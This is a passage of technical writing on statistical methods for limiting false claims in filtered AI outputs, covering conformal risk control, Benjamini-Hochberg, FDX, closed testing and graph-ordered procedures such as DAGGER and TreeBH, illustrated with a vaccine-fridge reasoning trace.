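The filter made the remaining answers more reliable, but at the 5% limit it left five out of six questions without an answer, and the answers that remained contained an unsupported claim more than twice as often as the limit suggests. In the last column, the guarantee for non-empty answers looks weaker at 5% than at 10% only because the calibration set is small. With 30 calibration questions, the filter can allow errors only in steps of 1/31, so the 10% limit is in effect 3/31 (9.7%) and the 5% limit is 1/31 (3.2%). Dividing each by its share of non-empty answers gives about 19% in both cases. The stricter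 limit removed two thirds of the answers that remained at 10% without improving the guarantee for the rest.

The same model did much better on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. At the 5% limit, 51% of its answers were not empty, and 4.4% of those had an unsupported claim. All these figures are rough because Rehman and Yeh used 60 questions per dataset and tested on 30 at a time, so 17% is about five answers. The model also judged whether the evidence supported its own claims.

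Empty outputs were rarer in Cheung and colleagues' experiments. At a 5% limit, CROP removed everything from 6.4% of the GSM8K traces and from none of the arithmetic traces. But a non-empty output can still be useless to the person who has to act. After coherent filtering at 0.10, the fridge trace contains the correct amount of charge the battery can deliver but no advice about the vaccines.

Only the outputs that still contain the recommendation matter to the clinic. If only 40 out of 100 do, guaranteeing the clinic's 5% requires a limit of 2%, which in turn requires at least 49 calibration traces. A limit that strict would probably also remove the recommendation from some of the 40, in which case even 2% would be too lenient.

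## Setting a limit on the share of false claims

A per-output limit counts an output with one false claim in fifty as a complete failure, so a filter has to remove a lot of true text to meet it. A pharmacist who will check the claims anyway may prefer a longer list with a few errors, which a limit on the false discovery rate (FDR) allows.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Suppose a model reads the expiry dates off eight vaccine boxes, and the pharmacist wants an FDR of at most 10% among the dates the check accepts. The null hypothesis for each date is that the model misread it. The clinic has kept 199 past misreadings with their verifier scores. If 11 of them scored at least as high as a new date, that date's p-value is $(1+11)/(199+1) = 0.06$.

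Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th one with $kq/m$, where $q$ is the FDR limit. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and accepts the $k$ claims with the smallest p-values.

| Rank $k$ | p-value | Threshold $0.10k/8$ | Estimated false share $8p/k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 4.0% |
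| 2 | 0.020 | 0.0250 | 8.0% |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.0375 | 10.7% |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.0500 | 9.0% |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.0625 | 9.6% |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.0750 | 12.0% |
| 7 | 0.340 | 0.0875 | 38.9% |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.1000 | 62.0% |

The largest rank that passes is 5, so the check accepts five dates, including the third, even though it misses its own threshold. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level would accept only the first.

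The last column shows why this works, in a form that Katsevich and Ramdas also use. If the model had misread all eight dates, on average about $8 \times 0.06 = 0.48$ of them would have a p-value of 0.06 or less. Dividing 0.48 by the five dates accepted at that cutoff gives an estimated false share of 9.6%. The procedure accepts the longest list whose estimate is at most 10%.

The estimate is pessimistic because the model probably didn't misread all eight dates. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives the tighter limit for independent p-values, which is $q$ times the share of tested claims that are wrong. If the model misread two of the eight dates, the FDR is at most 2.5%. An overseer who knew this could run the procedure with $q$ set to 40%, accept seven dates and still have an FDR of at most 10%. The tighter limit matters more for a model that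 is usually right than for a genetics study, where most null hypotheses are true. But to use it, the overseer has to know how often the model is wrong on the new cases.

Small calibration sets also limit the procedure, because they keep p-values from getting very small. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026), which tests whether image generators have memorised pictures, notes that with $N$ control images, no p-value can be below $1/(N+1)$. With the paper's 300 controls, 61 tests and 5% limit, the procedure must select either no images or at least five. If the clinic had only 30 past misreadings, its smallest possible p-value would be 0.032, and the check would accept either none of the eight dates or at least three.

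### When p-values depend on one another

The eight p-values aren't independent, because they are all computed from the same 199 misreadings. If few of those misreadings happened to have high scores, all eight p-values would be too low. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that the procedure still controls the FDR if the calibration cases and the new cases whose null is true are exchangeable as a group, given the scores of the other new cases.

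This is plausible for dates on separate boxes but doubtful for claims from one trace. Claims 5 to 8 of the fridge trace are false because of claim 3, so they have more in common than wrong claims from unrelated traces. The procedure therefore suits a batch with one conclusion from each trace better than the steps of a single trace.

Dividing $q$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$ makes the procedure valid under any dependence. For eight claims, the divisor is about 2.72, so the pharmacist's 10% becomes 3.7%, and the check accepts nothing. Li and colleagues include the same correction in the thresholds they use to limit false alarms about hallucinations.

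For about twenty years, statisticians believed that the uncorrected procedure was also safe for two-sided tests on correlated, normally distributed data, and many simulations supported this. Dobriban disproved it with a proof that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. In the counterexample, the procedure's FDR is above 1.04% when the nominal limit is 1%. The excess is small, and the counterexample doesn't apply directly to a verifier's p-values, which are usually one-sided. But it is a reason to put less trust in simulations that show a method working under dependence.

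### What a 10% average can hide

The table compares two sets of ten outputs, with ten claims in each output.

| | One false claim in every output | One wholly false output in ten |
|---|---|---|
| FDR | 10% | 10% |
| Per-output error rate | 100% | 10% |
| Outputs more than 20% false | 0% | 10% |

A pharmacist who checks one random claim per list will always catch a wholly false list, but will miss a single false claim nine times out of ten. Someone who uses the lists unchecked has more to fear from the wholly false list, which causes a disaster one time in ten, than from one false claim in every list, which causes a small error each time. The remedy is to limit the per-output error rate, or the chance that the false share exceeds some tolerated level, as well as the FDR. The check then accepts fewer claims.

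The FDR also depends on whether one averages over outputs or over claims. Suppose output A consists of one false claim, and output B has 99 claims, all true. The false shares are 100% and 0%, so the average per output is 50%. Pooling the claims gives one false claim in 100, or 1%. If the outputs go to two different clinics, 50% is more informative, because one clinic receives only a false claim. If one pharmacist works through all 100 claims, 1% is more informative, because it is the share of false claims the pharmacist sees.

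An overseer should therefore state which average the limit applies to and report both averages. Running Benjamini-Hochberg once on all 100 claims controls only the pooled average. A limit on the average per output protects the clinic with the short output, but calibrating it requires whole labelled outputs, and a few short ones can make the threshold stricter for everyone.

A third problem is that padding lowers the share of false claims without correcting any of them. The fridge trace has one local error in eight claims, or 12.5%. Adding two trivial truths, such as "a day has 24 hours", lowers this to 10%, but the power draw is still wrong. Padding can also get doubtful claims accepted. If the model also reads sixteen perfectly legible boxes, each with a p-value of 0.005, the date with a p-value of 0.09 moves from sixth of eight to 22nd of 24. Its estimated false share falls from 12% to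 $24 \times 0.09/22 = 9.8\%$, so the check now accepts it.

One remedy is to leave trivial claims out of the test or give them little weight, as in the weighted FDR. Someone other than the model must then decide which claims matter before seeing the results. Another remedy is to limit the expected number of false claims, which padding can't reduce. A fixed limit is stricter for longer outputs, because an average of half a false claim is 5% of a 10-claim list but 0.5% of a 100-claim list.

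### When a stricter filter raises the share

Benjamini-Hochberg sets a new cutoff for each batch, while conformal filters choose one threshold from past outputs and apply it to every new output. The standard calibration doesn't apply to the share of false claims, because that share can rise as the filter gets stricter. If one of an output's ten claims is false and a stricter threshold removes five true ones, the share rises from 10% to 20%.

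The average over many outputs can rise and fall in the same way. Suppose that, going from the strictest threshold to the loosest, the average false share in the calibration set is 3%, 7%, 12%, 9% and 14%. If the limit is 10%, standard conformal risk control chooses the loosest threshold within the limit, the one at 9%, even though the drop from 12% to 9% may be due to chance.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, search in the other direction. Their method starts at the strictest threshold and stops before the first one that breaks the limit, so here it would choose the threshold at 7%. It also adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to the average, to allow for the new output. They prove that

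$$E[\text{loss on the new output}] \le \alpha + K\varepsilon,$$

where $K$ limits how fast the loss can change as the threshold moves, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far the chosen threshold moves, on average, when one calibration case is replaced. The theorem fits the false share poorly. The share in a single output jumps whenever a claim crosses the threshold, so no finite $K$ exists for a continuous threshold. On a grid of thresholds $K$ is finite, but it can be so large that the bound means little.

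Their experiment is therefore better evidence for this use than the theorem is. It used MedLFQA, a set of about 4,850 medical questions, with the same GPT-3.5 answers that Cherian and colleagues had filtered. GPT-4o had split the answers into claims, and GPT-3.5 had labelled each claim by comparing it with a reference answer. Prinster and colleagues scored the claims by the model's confidence and tried 200 thresholds for each of 20 limits, from 0.5% to 10%. They calibrated on 70% of the questions, tested on the other 30%, and averaged the results over 25 random splits.

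The average false share stayed at or below the limit every time. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One alternative replaces each answer's false share with the highest share it reaches at any stricter threshold. This removes more claims than necessary because different answers reach their highest shares at different thresholds, and the alternative averages those highest shares together. The other, Learn Then Test, provides a stronger guarantee, with high confidence in the chosen threshold, but removes more claims. The results rely on GPT-3.5's labels, so a false claim that it labelled as true counts as true.

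*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) addresses the pooled version for a check that accepts or rejects one prediction per case. Each rejected prediction has a loss of $\alpha$, each accepted correct one 0, and each accepted wrong one 1. The average loss is at most $\alpha$ exactly when at most a share $\alpha$ of the accepted predictions is wrong. The share of accepted predictions that are wrong is the figure the clinic needs for its recommendations.

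For limits below 50%, Angelopoulos shows that the average loss can exceed $\alpha$ by at most $2(1-\alpha)E[K]/(n+1)$. Here $K$ is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of cases when one case is left out. With 999 calibration cases, a 5% limit and an average $K$ of 5, the excess is at most 0.95 percentage points. Limiting the error rate among accepted recommendations requires dividing this excess by the share accepted, a step that Angelopoulos's own corollary omits. If the check accepts half of the recommendations, up to 6.9% of the accepted ones could be wrong. To be sure that this error rate stays within 5%, the clinic would have to set the limit at about 3%.

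Testing more thresholds also increases the excess over the limit. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that with $m$ thresholds and $n$ calibration cases, this excess is of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, and that the standard selection rule cannot achieve a better rate. Halving the excess takes four times as many calibration cases. Going from ten thresholds to 1,000 increases the excess by only about 70%.

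### How 10% becomes 17%

Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, put exact numbers on this price. They filter image descriptions by asking the model that wrote them whether each claim is true and using the probability it assigns to "yes" as the score. They then limit the average false share with Hoeffding's inequality. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the true average exceeds the measured one by more than

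$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at most $\delta$. For 400 calibration images and 90% confidence, this margin is 5.4 percentage points, so a threshold passes a 10% test if its measured false share is at most 4.6%.

But the method searches up to 20,000 thresholds and picks the loosest one that passes. To cover them all, a Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by 20,000, which raises the margin to 12.4 points. With the extra 7 points, the nominal 10% guarantee becomes 17%. This bound can't give a true 10% guarantee with 400 images, because even a threshold with no measured errors would have a margin above 10 points. Choosing 200 candidate thresholds beforehand would lower the guarantee to about 14.4%.

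The measured false share was much lower than 17%. For the model LLaVA-1.5 on 100 test photographs, it averaged 5.4%, compared with 10.2% for an earlier method that uses an external verifier. Both figures count a description with no remaining claims as having no errors. The new method removed every claim from 25% of the descriptions, and the earlier one did so for 57%. Among the descriptions that still contained claims, the average false share was therefore 7.2% with the new method and about 24% with the earlier one.

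Atabuzzaman and colleagues also tested the effect of mistakes in the calibration labels. When they flipped 5% of the labels at random, the share of empty descriptions rose from 25% to 54%, and with 15% flipped it reached 77%. The share of false claims fell to almost zero, because the flips made the model look less reliable than it was, which led to a stricter threshold. An annotator who consistently overlooks the same kind of error would instead make the model look more reliable than it is, which would loosen the threshold and let more false claims through.

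### Limiting the chance of a bad output

The false discovery exceedance (FDX) is the chance that the share of false claims is above a tolerated level $\gamma$. For short outputs, it may equal the per-output error rate. With $\gamma = 10\%$, one false claim among nine or fewer already exceeds the limit, so any error in the eight-claim fridge trace counts as a failure.

An FDR limit implies a weak FDX limit through Markov's inequality. If the false share reaches $\gamma$ in some fraction of outputs, those outputs alone contribute at least $\gamma$ times that fraction to the average. So

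$$\Pr(\mathrm{FDP} \ge \gamma) \le \frac{\mathrm{FDR}}{\gamma}.$$

With an FDR of 10%, the chance that an output is at least 20% false could be as high as 50%. To guarantee a chance of at most 5%, the FDR would have to be 1%, and at that limit the pharmacist's check accepts none of the eight dates. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Goeman, Meijer and colleagues, 2017) gives a tighter bound for lists that Benjamini-Hochberg selects. It multiplies the Markov bound on the false share by an upper limit, computed from the same data, on the share of all tested claims that are wrong. If that limit is 40%, a guarantee that at most 20% of the list is false becomes a guarantee of at most 8%, with the same confidence.

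One can also calibrate the FDX on whole outputs, as with the per-output rate. The chance of exceeding $\gamma$ isn't monotone in the threshold either, so an output must count as failed if its false share is above $\gamma$ at the current threshold or any stricter one. The standard guarantee then applies, but the rule is harsh. For $\gamma = 20\%$, if one of an output's four most trusted claims is false, the output fails at every threshold that accepts all four, even if forty true claims follow.

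Katsevich and Ramdas measured how much an FDX-style guarantee reduces the number of findings, using genetic data from the UK Biobank, a study of half a million people. The table shows how many regions of the genome they could link to each trait. The guarantees in the last three columns hold with 95% confidence.

| Trait | FDR at most 10% | At most 20% false | At most 10% false | At most 5% false |
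|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 3,284 | 2,175 | 1,670 | 1,096 |
| Platelet count | 1,460 | 1,071 | 813 | 539 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 514 | 295 | 100 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 50 | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring confidence in a 10% limit eliminates about half the discoveries for height and platelet count, and all of them for diabetes, which has the shortest list. A reasoning trace with eight or twenty claims is closer to the diabetes row. The estimate for the pharmacist's six best dates was 12%. If her p-values were independent, Katsevich and Ramdas's formula for sorted p-values would guarantee with 95% confidence only that at most three of those six dates are wrong.

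A milder option is to control the median false share. Hemerik (2026), in *Nonparametric methods controlling the median of the false discovery proportion*, recommends this because FDX methods find little when both $\gamma$ and the permitted chance of exceeding it are small. The method is for cases where people expect most null hypotheses to be false, such as food safety tests or checks on a mostly reliable model. It estimates the number of false acceptances by counting the results that fall equally far on the wrong side of the required standard. If 40 results are well above the standard and two are equally far below it, the estimate is two false acceptances in 40, or 5%. This requires the errors in the results to be symmetric. A system could also easily meet a median limit while doing great harm, since 49 outputs in 100 could be entirely false as long as the other 51 contained no false claims.

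### Closed testing on three claims

Goeman and Solari use closed testing to bound the number of false claims in any set the user picks. The three figures that the fridge trace starts from give a simple example. Claim 1 is the battery's capacity, claim 2 the usable share and claim 3 the fridge's power draw. Suppose that testing the null hypothesis "this claim is wrong" gives them p-values of 0.01, 0.06 and 0.08. The table applies Fisher's method to every combination of the claims, comparing the sum of $-2\ln p$ with a critical value. The method requires independence, which is plausible here because none of the three claims rests on another.

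| Combination | Sum | Critical value | Rejected? | False claims in this set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 6.0 | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 6.0 | no | at most 1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 6.0 | no | at most 1 |
| 1, 2 | 14.8 | 9.5 | yes | at most 1 |
| 1, 3 | 14.3 | 9.5 | yes | at most 1 |
| 2, 3 | 10.7 | 9.5 | yes | at most 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19.9 | 12.6 | yes | at most 1 |

Claim 1 passes because the test rejects every combination that contains it, including claim 1 alone. Claims 2 and 3 fail individually, but the test rejects the hypothesis that both are false. The largest combination it doesn't reject contains only one claim, so with 95% confidence at most one of the three claims is false. All seven bounds in the last column hold simultaneously with that confidence.

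If the fridge really draws 1.2 kW, claim 3 is the false one and the bounds are correct. An engineer with time to check two figures can use the bounds to choose claims 2 and 3.

Choosing the set after seeing the bounds weakens the guarantee. In another of Goeman and Solari's examples, a standard program selected four out of ten body measurements as predictors of weight in 22 men. Closed testing on all ten guaranteed that at least one of the four really mattered. If the researchers had named those four in advance, the guarantee would have been at least two.

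For lists too long to test every combination, Goeman, Meijer and colleagues found an exact shortcut using the Simes test, which rejects a combination of $k$ claims if its $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $i\alpha/k$ for some $i$. Once the p-values are sorted and one number is computed from the whole list, finding the bound for any chosen set takes time proportional to the set's size. The Simes thresholds are the same as those of Benjamini-Hochberg, and the method never guarantees more true claims in a set than Benjamini-Hochberg would accept from it at the same level. The user accepts less but gets a confidence statement about each set instead of an average. The method works best on long lists, where the guaranteed share of true claims doesn't shrink as the list grows.

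*Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions* (Goeman, Hemerik and Solari, 2019) proves that any method for limiting the chance of too many false discoveries either is a form of closed testing or can be improved by one. This covers the per-output rate and the FDX, but not the FDR, which is an average. The paper also shows how to extend a guarantee from one set to others without weakening the original guarantee. Suppose an FDX method accepts 40 claims and guarantees that at most 10% of them, or four, are false. Any ten of those claims must then include at least six true ones. But this gives no guarantee for a set of four, because all four could be false.

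## Testing claims in the order of their dependencies

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure doesn't account for which claims depend on which, so it can flag the fridge's power draw and still accept the advice to leave the vaccines in place. Statisticians have developed methods that prevent this, mostly for genetics. These methods arrange the hypotheses in a tree or graph and test them in the order of the arrows, setting each hypothesis's threshold according to its position.

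### Parents before children

A claim's parents are the claims with arrows pointing directly to it, and its children are the claims it points to. Under the basic rule, a check may accept a claim only if it has accepted all the claim's parents. This means that all the ancestors of an accepted claim have also been accepted.

In genetics, the rule follows from logic. The Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological processes, assigns a set of genes to each process, with arrows from larger sets to the smaller sets they contain. If no gene in a set is linked to a disease, no gene in any subset is either. Ramdas, Chen and colleagues (2018) call this pattern the strong heredity principle in *DAGGER*: if a null hypothesis is false, all its parents are false too. If the null is "this claim is wrong", the principle means that a sound claim has only sound parents.

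A reasoning trace satisfies the principle only if inherited errors count as errors. Suppose the fridge actually draws 1.2 kW. "The fridge needs 8 kWh" is then calculated correctly from a wrong parent claim, so the principle fails if only local errors count. Counting inherited errors too means that a claim is sound only when it and all its ancestors are, so the principle holds by definition. The null hypothesis for each claim should therefore be "this claim, or something it depends on, is wrong".

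Existing checks don't always follow the parent-first rule. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), a language model derives conclusions from stated premises, and a prover checks each derivation against the supports the model cites. The prover accepts a derivation that follows from its supports even if it has rejected one of them. The paper reports that 12.8% of accepted derivations on FOLIO, the logic dataset with the most natural wording, cited a rejected support, as did 1.5% and 4.7% on two other datasets. The parent-first rule would have stopped all of these, but the system relied on such derivations in changing 30 of its answers, and 25 of the changed answers were correct.

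The rule also saves work, which matters if experts have to examine the claims. Once a check flags claim 3, nobody needs to examine claims 5, 6, 7 and 8.

### Familywise control on a graph

On a simple chain, testing the steps in order gives the same per-output guarantee with a much less strict test of each step. Suppose a check tests each step of a 20-step chain at 5% and stops at the first one that fails. The output can contain a false claim only if the first false claim passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Without the ordering, a Bonferroni correction would require testing each step at 0.25%.

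A branching graph can have several first false claims, one on each branch, so the branches have to share the 5%. Ramdas and colleagues describe a 2008 method by Meinshausen that does this for trees, where each claim has at most one parent. It tests claim $i$ at level

$$\alpha\,\frac{\ell_i}{L},$$

where $L$ is the number of leaves (claims with no children) and $\ell_i$ is the number of leaves at or below claim $i$.

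The same formula works on a graph if the leaf count of a claim with several parents is split equally among them. Whenever the check accepts a false claim, it also accepts a first false claim, which is either that claim or one of its ancestors. No first false claim is an ancestor of another, so their leaf counts add up to at most $L$. Their chances of passing therefore add up to at most $\alpha$, however the p-values depend on one another.

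*Efficient Multiple Testing Adjustment for Hierarchical Inference* (2021) points to a more elaborate familywise method for graphs by Meijer and Goeman. The adjustment may sometimes be unnecessary. *Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order* (2026) notes that a procedure can only produce a false positive deep in a tree if it gets that far. If tests along the way often fail to reject false nulls, that alone can keep the familywise error rate within its limit. For an overseer, though, this would mean relying on the verifier to flag many sound claims.

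### How DAGGER sets its thresholds

DAGGER, the procedure by Ramdas and colleagues, controls the false discovery rate (FDR) on a graph. It uses two counts for each claim. The effective number of leaves, $\ell_i$, is the count just described, and the effective number of nodes, $m_i$, does the same for all claims:

$$\ell_i = \sum_{b} \frac{\ell_b}{\text{parents of } b}, \qquad m_i = 1 + \sum_{b} \frac{m_b}{\text{parents of } b}.$$

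The sums run over the children $b$ of claim $i$, and a leaf has $\ell_i = m_i = 1$. Claim 6 of the fridge trace has two effective nodes, itself and claim 7. It has two parents, claims 4 and 5, so it adds one effective node to each. The leaf counts of the roots, which are the claims with no parents, add up to 2 (claims 7 and 8 are the leaves), and their node counts add up to 8.

DAGGER then works through the graph by depth, which is the length of the longest path from a root, plus one. Claims 1, 2 and 3 have depth 1, claims 4, 5 and 8 depth 2, claim 6 depth 3 and claim 7 depth 4. A claim whose parents have all passed faces the threshold

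$$\alpha\,\frac{\ell_i}{L}\cdot\frac{m_i + r + R - 1}{m_i},$$

where $R$ is the number of claims accepted at earlier depths and $r$ the number accepted at the current one. As in Benjamini-Hochberg, $r$ is the largest number for which at least $r$ claims meet their thresholds.

The first factor is Meinshausen's familywise level. The second is at least 1 and grows as the check accepts more claims, because each false claim then makes up a smaller share of those accepted. The table shows the thresholds for the fridge trace at an FDR limit of 10% if every claim passes in turn.

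| Claim | $\ell_i$ | $m_i$ | Familywise level | DAGGER threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Battery stores 12 kWh | 1/4 | 2 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| 2. 90% is usable | 1/4 | 2 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| 3. Fridge draws 0.8 kW | 3/2 | 4 | 0.075 | 0.1125 |
| 4. 10.8 kWh is usable | 1/2 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.0875 |
| 5. Fridge needs 8 kWh | 1/2 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.0875 |
| 8. About 19 kWh a day | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
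| 6. Supply exceeds need | 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 7. Leave the vaccines | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

For claim 7, the calculation is $0.10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (1 + 1 + 7 - 1)/1 = 0.40$.

The thresholds drop when claims fail. Suppose claims 1, 2 and 3 have p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30. With $r = 3$, three claims must meet their thresholds, but only claims 1 and 2 do. With $r = 2$, the threshold for claims 1 and 2 drops to about 0.019, so only claim 1 passes. The procedure therefore settles on $r = 1$ and accepts claim 1 alone. It can't test any more claims, because claim 4 depends on claim 2, and claims 5 and 8 depend on claim 3. Claim 2, the usable share of the battery, would have passed on the same evidence if claim 3, the power draw, had looked sound.

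Ramdas and colleagues prove that DAGGER keeps the FDR at or below $\alpha$ on any graph if the p-values are independent or positively dependent. Positive dependence means, roughly, that when the p-value of one wrong claim is high, the other p-values tend to be high too. The limit holds after each depth, so an overseer can stop partway. A version with lower thresholds is valid however the p-values depend on one another. The adjustment that Ramdas and colleagues suggest lowers claim 7's threshold from 0.40 to about 0.28.

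They also prove results for graphs in which each parent hypothesis is that all its children's null hypotheses are true, as in the Gene Ontology. These results don't apply to reasoning, since every conclusion drawn from a premise can be wrong even if the premise is right.

The simulations used the full Gene Ontology graph, with 4,952 nodes, and a 494-node part of it. The FDR limit was 20%. Plain Benjamini-Hochberg detected the most true effects, since it can accept hypotheses whose parents it has not accepted. When many nulls were true, DAGGER detected more true effects than two earlier FDR methods for graphs did, and the FDR methods detected more than the familywise methods. But on the full graph, DAGGER detected fewer than LORD, a method designed for hypotheses in a single fixed order.

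DAGGER beat Benjamini-Hochberg on a two-layer graph with strong evidence in the top layer and weak evidence in the bottom one. A trace with solid premises and a doubtful conclusion has the same pattern. The advantage presumably came from DAGGER's looser thresholds in the bottom layer, which in a trace would also let a false conclusion pass more easily.

### The conclusion faces the weakest test

In the fridge trace, the nurse acts on claim 7, which has the loosest threshold. If it is the only false claim and the other seven pass, the check can accept the bad advice up to 40% of the time. The FDR is then at most $0.40 \times 1/8 = 5\%$, because only one of the eight accepted claims is false. The other half of the 10% limit is reserved for errors in claim 8, the daily consumption figure.

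An error at the start is less likely to go undetected. If the power draw is wrong, the advice can pass only if claim 3 also passes, which happens at most 11.25% of the time.

Longer chains make the problem worse. For a line of $m$ steps, DAGGER's threshold for step $i$ is

$$\frac{m\alpha}{m - i + 1}.$$

With ten steps and a 10% limit, this gives 0.10 for the first step, 0.17 for the fifth, 0.50 for the ninth and 1 for the tenth. A p-value can't be higher than 1, so once the first nine steps have passed, the conclusion passes regardless of the evidence. This is a calculation from the published formula, and Ramdas and colleagues don't discuss it. More generally, if a graph has $N$ claims and $L$ leaves, and the last claim tested is a leaf, its threshold is $\alpha N/L$ when all the others have passed. At a 10% limit, that last claim then passes automatically if the graph has at least ten claims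 per leaf.

The rule for a line still controls the FDR. Lynch and Guo (2016), in *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses*, attribute it to earlier work and note that it is valid under any dependence. Let step $i$ be the first false one. The accepted steps contain a false claim only if step $i$ passes, which happens with probability at most $m\alpha/(m-i+1)$. The false share is then at most $(m-i+1)/m$, which it reaches if every later step is also false and passes. The FDR is therefore at most the product of these two bounds, which is $\alpha$. If only the last of ten steps is false, accepting all ten every time gives a false share of 10%.

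FDR control doesn't require such loose thresholds for conclusions. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, propose a method called Focused BH for people who report only some of the hypotheses that pass. The user specifies a filter in advance, such as "drop every claim that has a flagged ancestor". For each cutoff $t$, the method estimates the false share as

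$$\frac{m\,t}{\text{number of claims left after filtering}}$$

and picks the largest cutoff for which the estimate is within the limit.

With the parent-first filter and a 10% limit, Focused BH accepts all eight fridge claims if every p-value is at most 0.10. The cutoff never exceeds the FDR limit, so a false conclusion with a valid p-value passes at most 10% of the time, however long the trace. The FDR guarantee also holds under positive dependence because this filter has the required property on any graph, as Bogomolov and Nandi (2025) note in *Leveraging the group structure of hypotheses for more powerful multiple testing*. However, Focused BH needs all the p-values at the start, whereas DAGGER can leave the children of flagged claims unexamined.

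### Counting only some of the accepted claims

DAGGER limits the false share among all accepted claims. Yekutieli's *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology* (2008) studied FDR control for hypotheses on a tree. Bogomolov and colleagues list three versions of the FDR that he discusses. The full-tree FDR covers every discovery, the level-restricted FDR covers only those at one chosen level, and the outer-node FDR covers only those with no further discoveries below them.

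These counts also make sense for a graph. The table applies them to the fridge trace with everything accepted and inherited errors included.

| What is wrong | Full tree | Outer nodes (7 and 8) | Last level (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power draw, claim 3 | 5/8 | 2/2 | 1/1 |
| Only the daily figure, claim 8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0/1 |
| Only the advice, claim 7 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/1 |

Only the last-level count separates a harmless error in the daily figure from bad advice.

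Outer nodes are where the accepted reasoning ends, which in many traces is before the final conclusion. The outer-node FDR can therefore be low even when many accepted conclusions are wrong. Suppose that out of 100 traces, 80 end at a correct intermediate claim, such as the usable charge, and 20 reach the advice, which is wrong in ten of them. If each trace has one outer node, the outer-node FDR is 10%, although half of the accepted advice is wrong.

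Controlling the ordinary FDR doesn't control the outer-node FDR either. Katsevich and colleagues give an example in which one of six discoveries is false, but only three are outer nodes and the false one is among them, so a third of the outer nodes are false. Controlling the familywise error rate for all discoveries does control it for the outer nodes, because removing claims from an error-free set can't add an error.

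Focused BH can control the outer-node FDR directly. If all eight fridge claims pass, only two are outer nodes, so the estimated FDR is $8t/2$ and every p-value has to be at most 0.025. On trees, Focused BH controls this rate under positive dependence. On general graphs, the proof requires independence, because accepting a claim can reduce the number of outer nodes. For example, if claims 4 and 5 are both outer nodes, accepting claim 6 replaces them with a single outer node.

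Yekutieli's own procedure runs Benjamini-Hochberg separately on the children of each accepted hypothesis, always at the same level. *Incorporating Phylogenetic Information in Microbiome Differential Abundance Studies* gives the resulting guarantee for leaves as

$$1.44\,\alpha\,\frac{\text{discoveries} + \text{families tested}}{\text{discoveries} + 1},$$

where a family is a set of hypotheses with the same parent. For a ten-step line with everything accepted, testing at 10% guarantees only about 26%. *Setwise Hierarchical Variable Selection and the Generalized Linear Step-Up Procedure* (2026) criticises the method for requiring independent p-values and for relying on a worst-case tree, which often makes it too strict. The paper also argues for combining the outer-node count with weights for importance. In the fridge trace, this would allow an overseer to give the advice far more weight than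 the daily figure.

### TreeBH

Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Hypotheses on a tree*, explain why limiting the overall FDR doesn't limit the FDR at each level. Suppose a study correctly links many variants in one gene to a disease, but also wrongly links a few variants scattered across other genes. Only a small share of the variant findings are false, but most of the gene findings may be. Similarly, a large number of sound premises can keep the overall FDR low even when a few conclusions are false.

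The selective FDR for a given level averages error shares family by family. Each accepted claim at that level gets an error of 1 if it is false and 0 otherwise. Each accepted parent then gets the average error of its accepted children, or 0 if it has none. Repeating this up to the root gives one number, and the selective FDR is the average of that number over repeated cases.

Suppose a model draws three sound claims from the fridge's power draw and one false claim from the freezer's. The pooled error rate is 25%, because one of the four claims is false. The selective count averages the error rates for the fridge (0%) and the freezer (100%), which gives 50%.

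The TreeBH procedure controls this rate at every level. It first runs Benjamini-Hochberg on the top level at the limit $q$, then tests the children of each accepted claim as a separate family. The limit for a family is $q$ multiplied by the share of claims accepted in each family on the path down to it. For example, if the procedure accepts two of four top-level claims, it tests the children of each accepted claim at $q/2$. If it then accepts one of three children in a family, it tests that child's children at $q/6$.

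When the steps form a line, each family has one claim, so TreeBH tests every step at $q$. The last of ten steps has a threshold of 0.10, compared with 1 under DAGGER. The selective FDR at the last level is the chance that the check accepts a false conclusion. TreeBH also allows any dependence between a claim's p-value and those of its ancestors, which suits reasoning. It requires positive dependence within families and with the siblings of ancestors, although a stricter version does not.

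TreeBH is hard to use for reasoning mainly because it allows each claim only one parent. This structure fits genetic hierarchies, which branch out, but a claim in an argument can depend on several premises. Claims 4 and 6 of the fridge trace each have two parents, so TreeBH doesn't apply to that trace. TreeBH would suit a report that draws many separate claims from each of a few figures.

Of these measures, the level-restricted FDR comes closest to protecting conclusions, but only if the conclusion is the only claim in its level. A long digression can be as deep as the conclusion, so the overseer has to define the level as "the claim someone will act on" rather than by depth alone. The FDR at that level is then the probability that the conclusion is both accepted and wrong, not the probability that an accepted conclusion is wrong.

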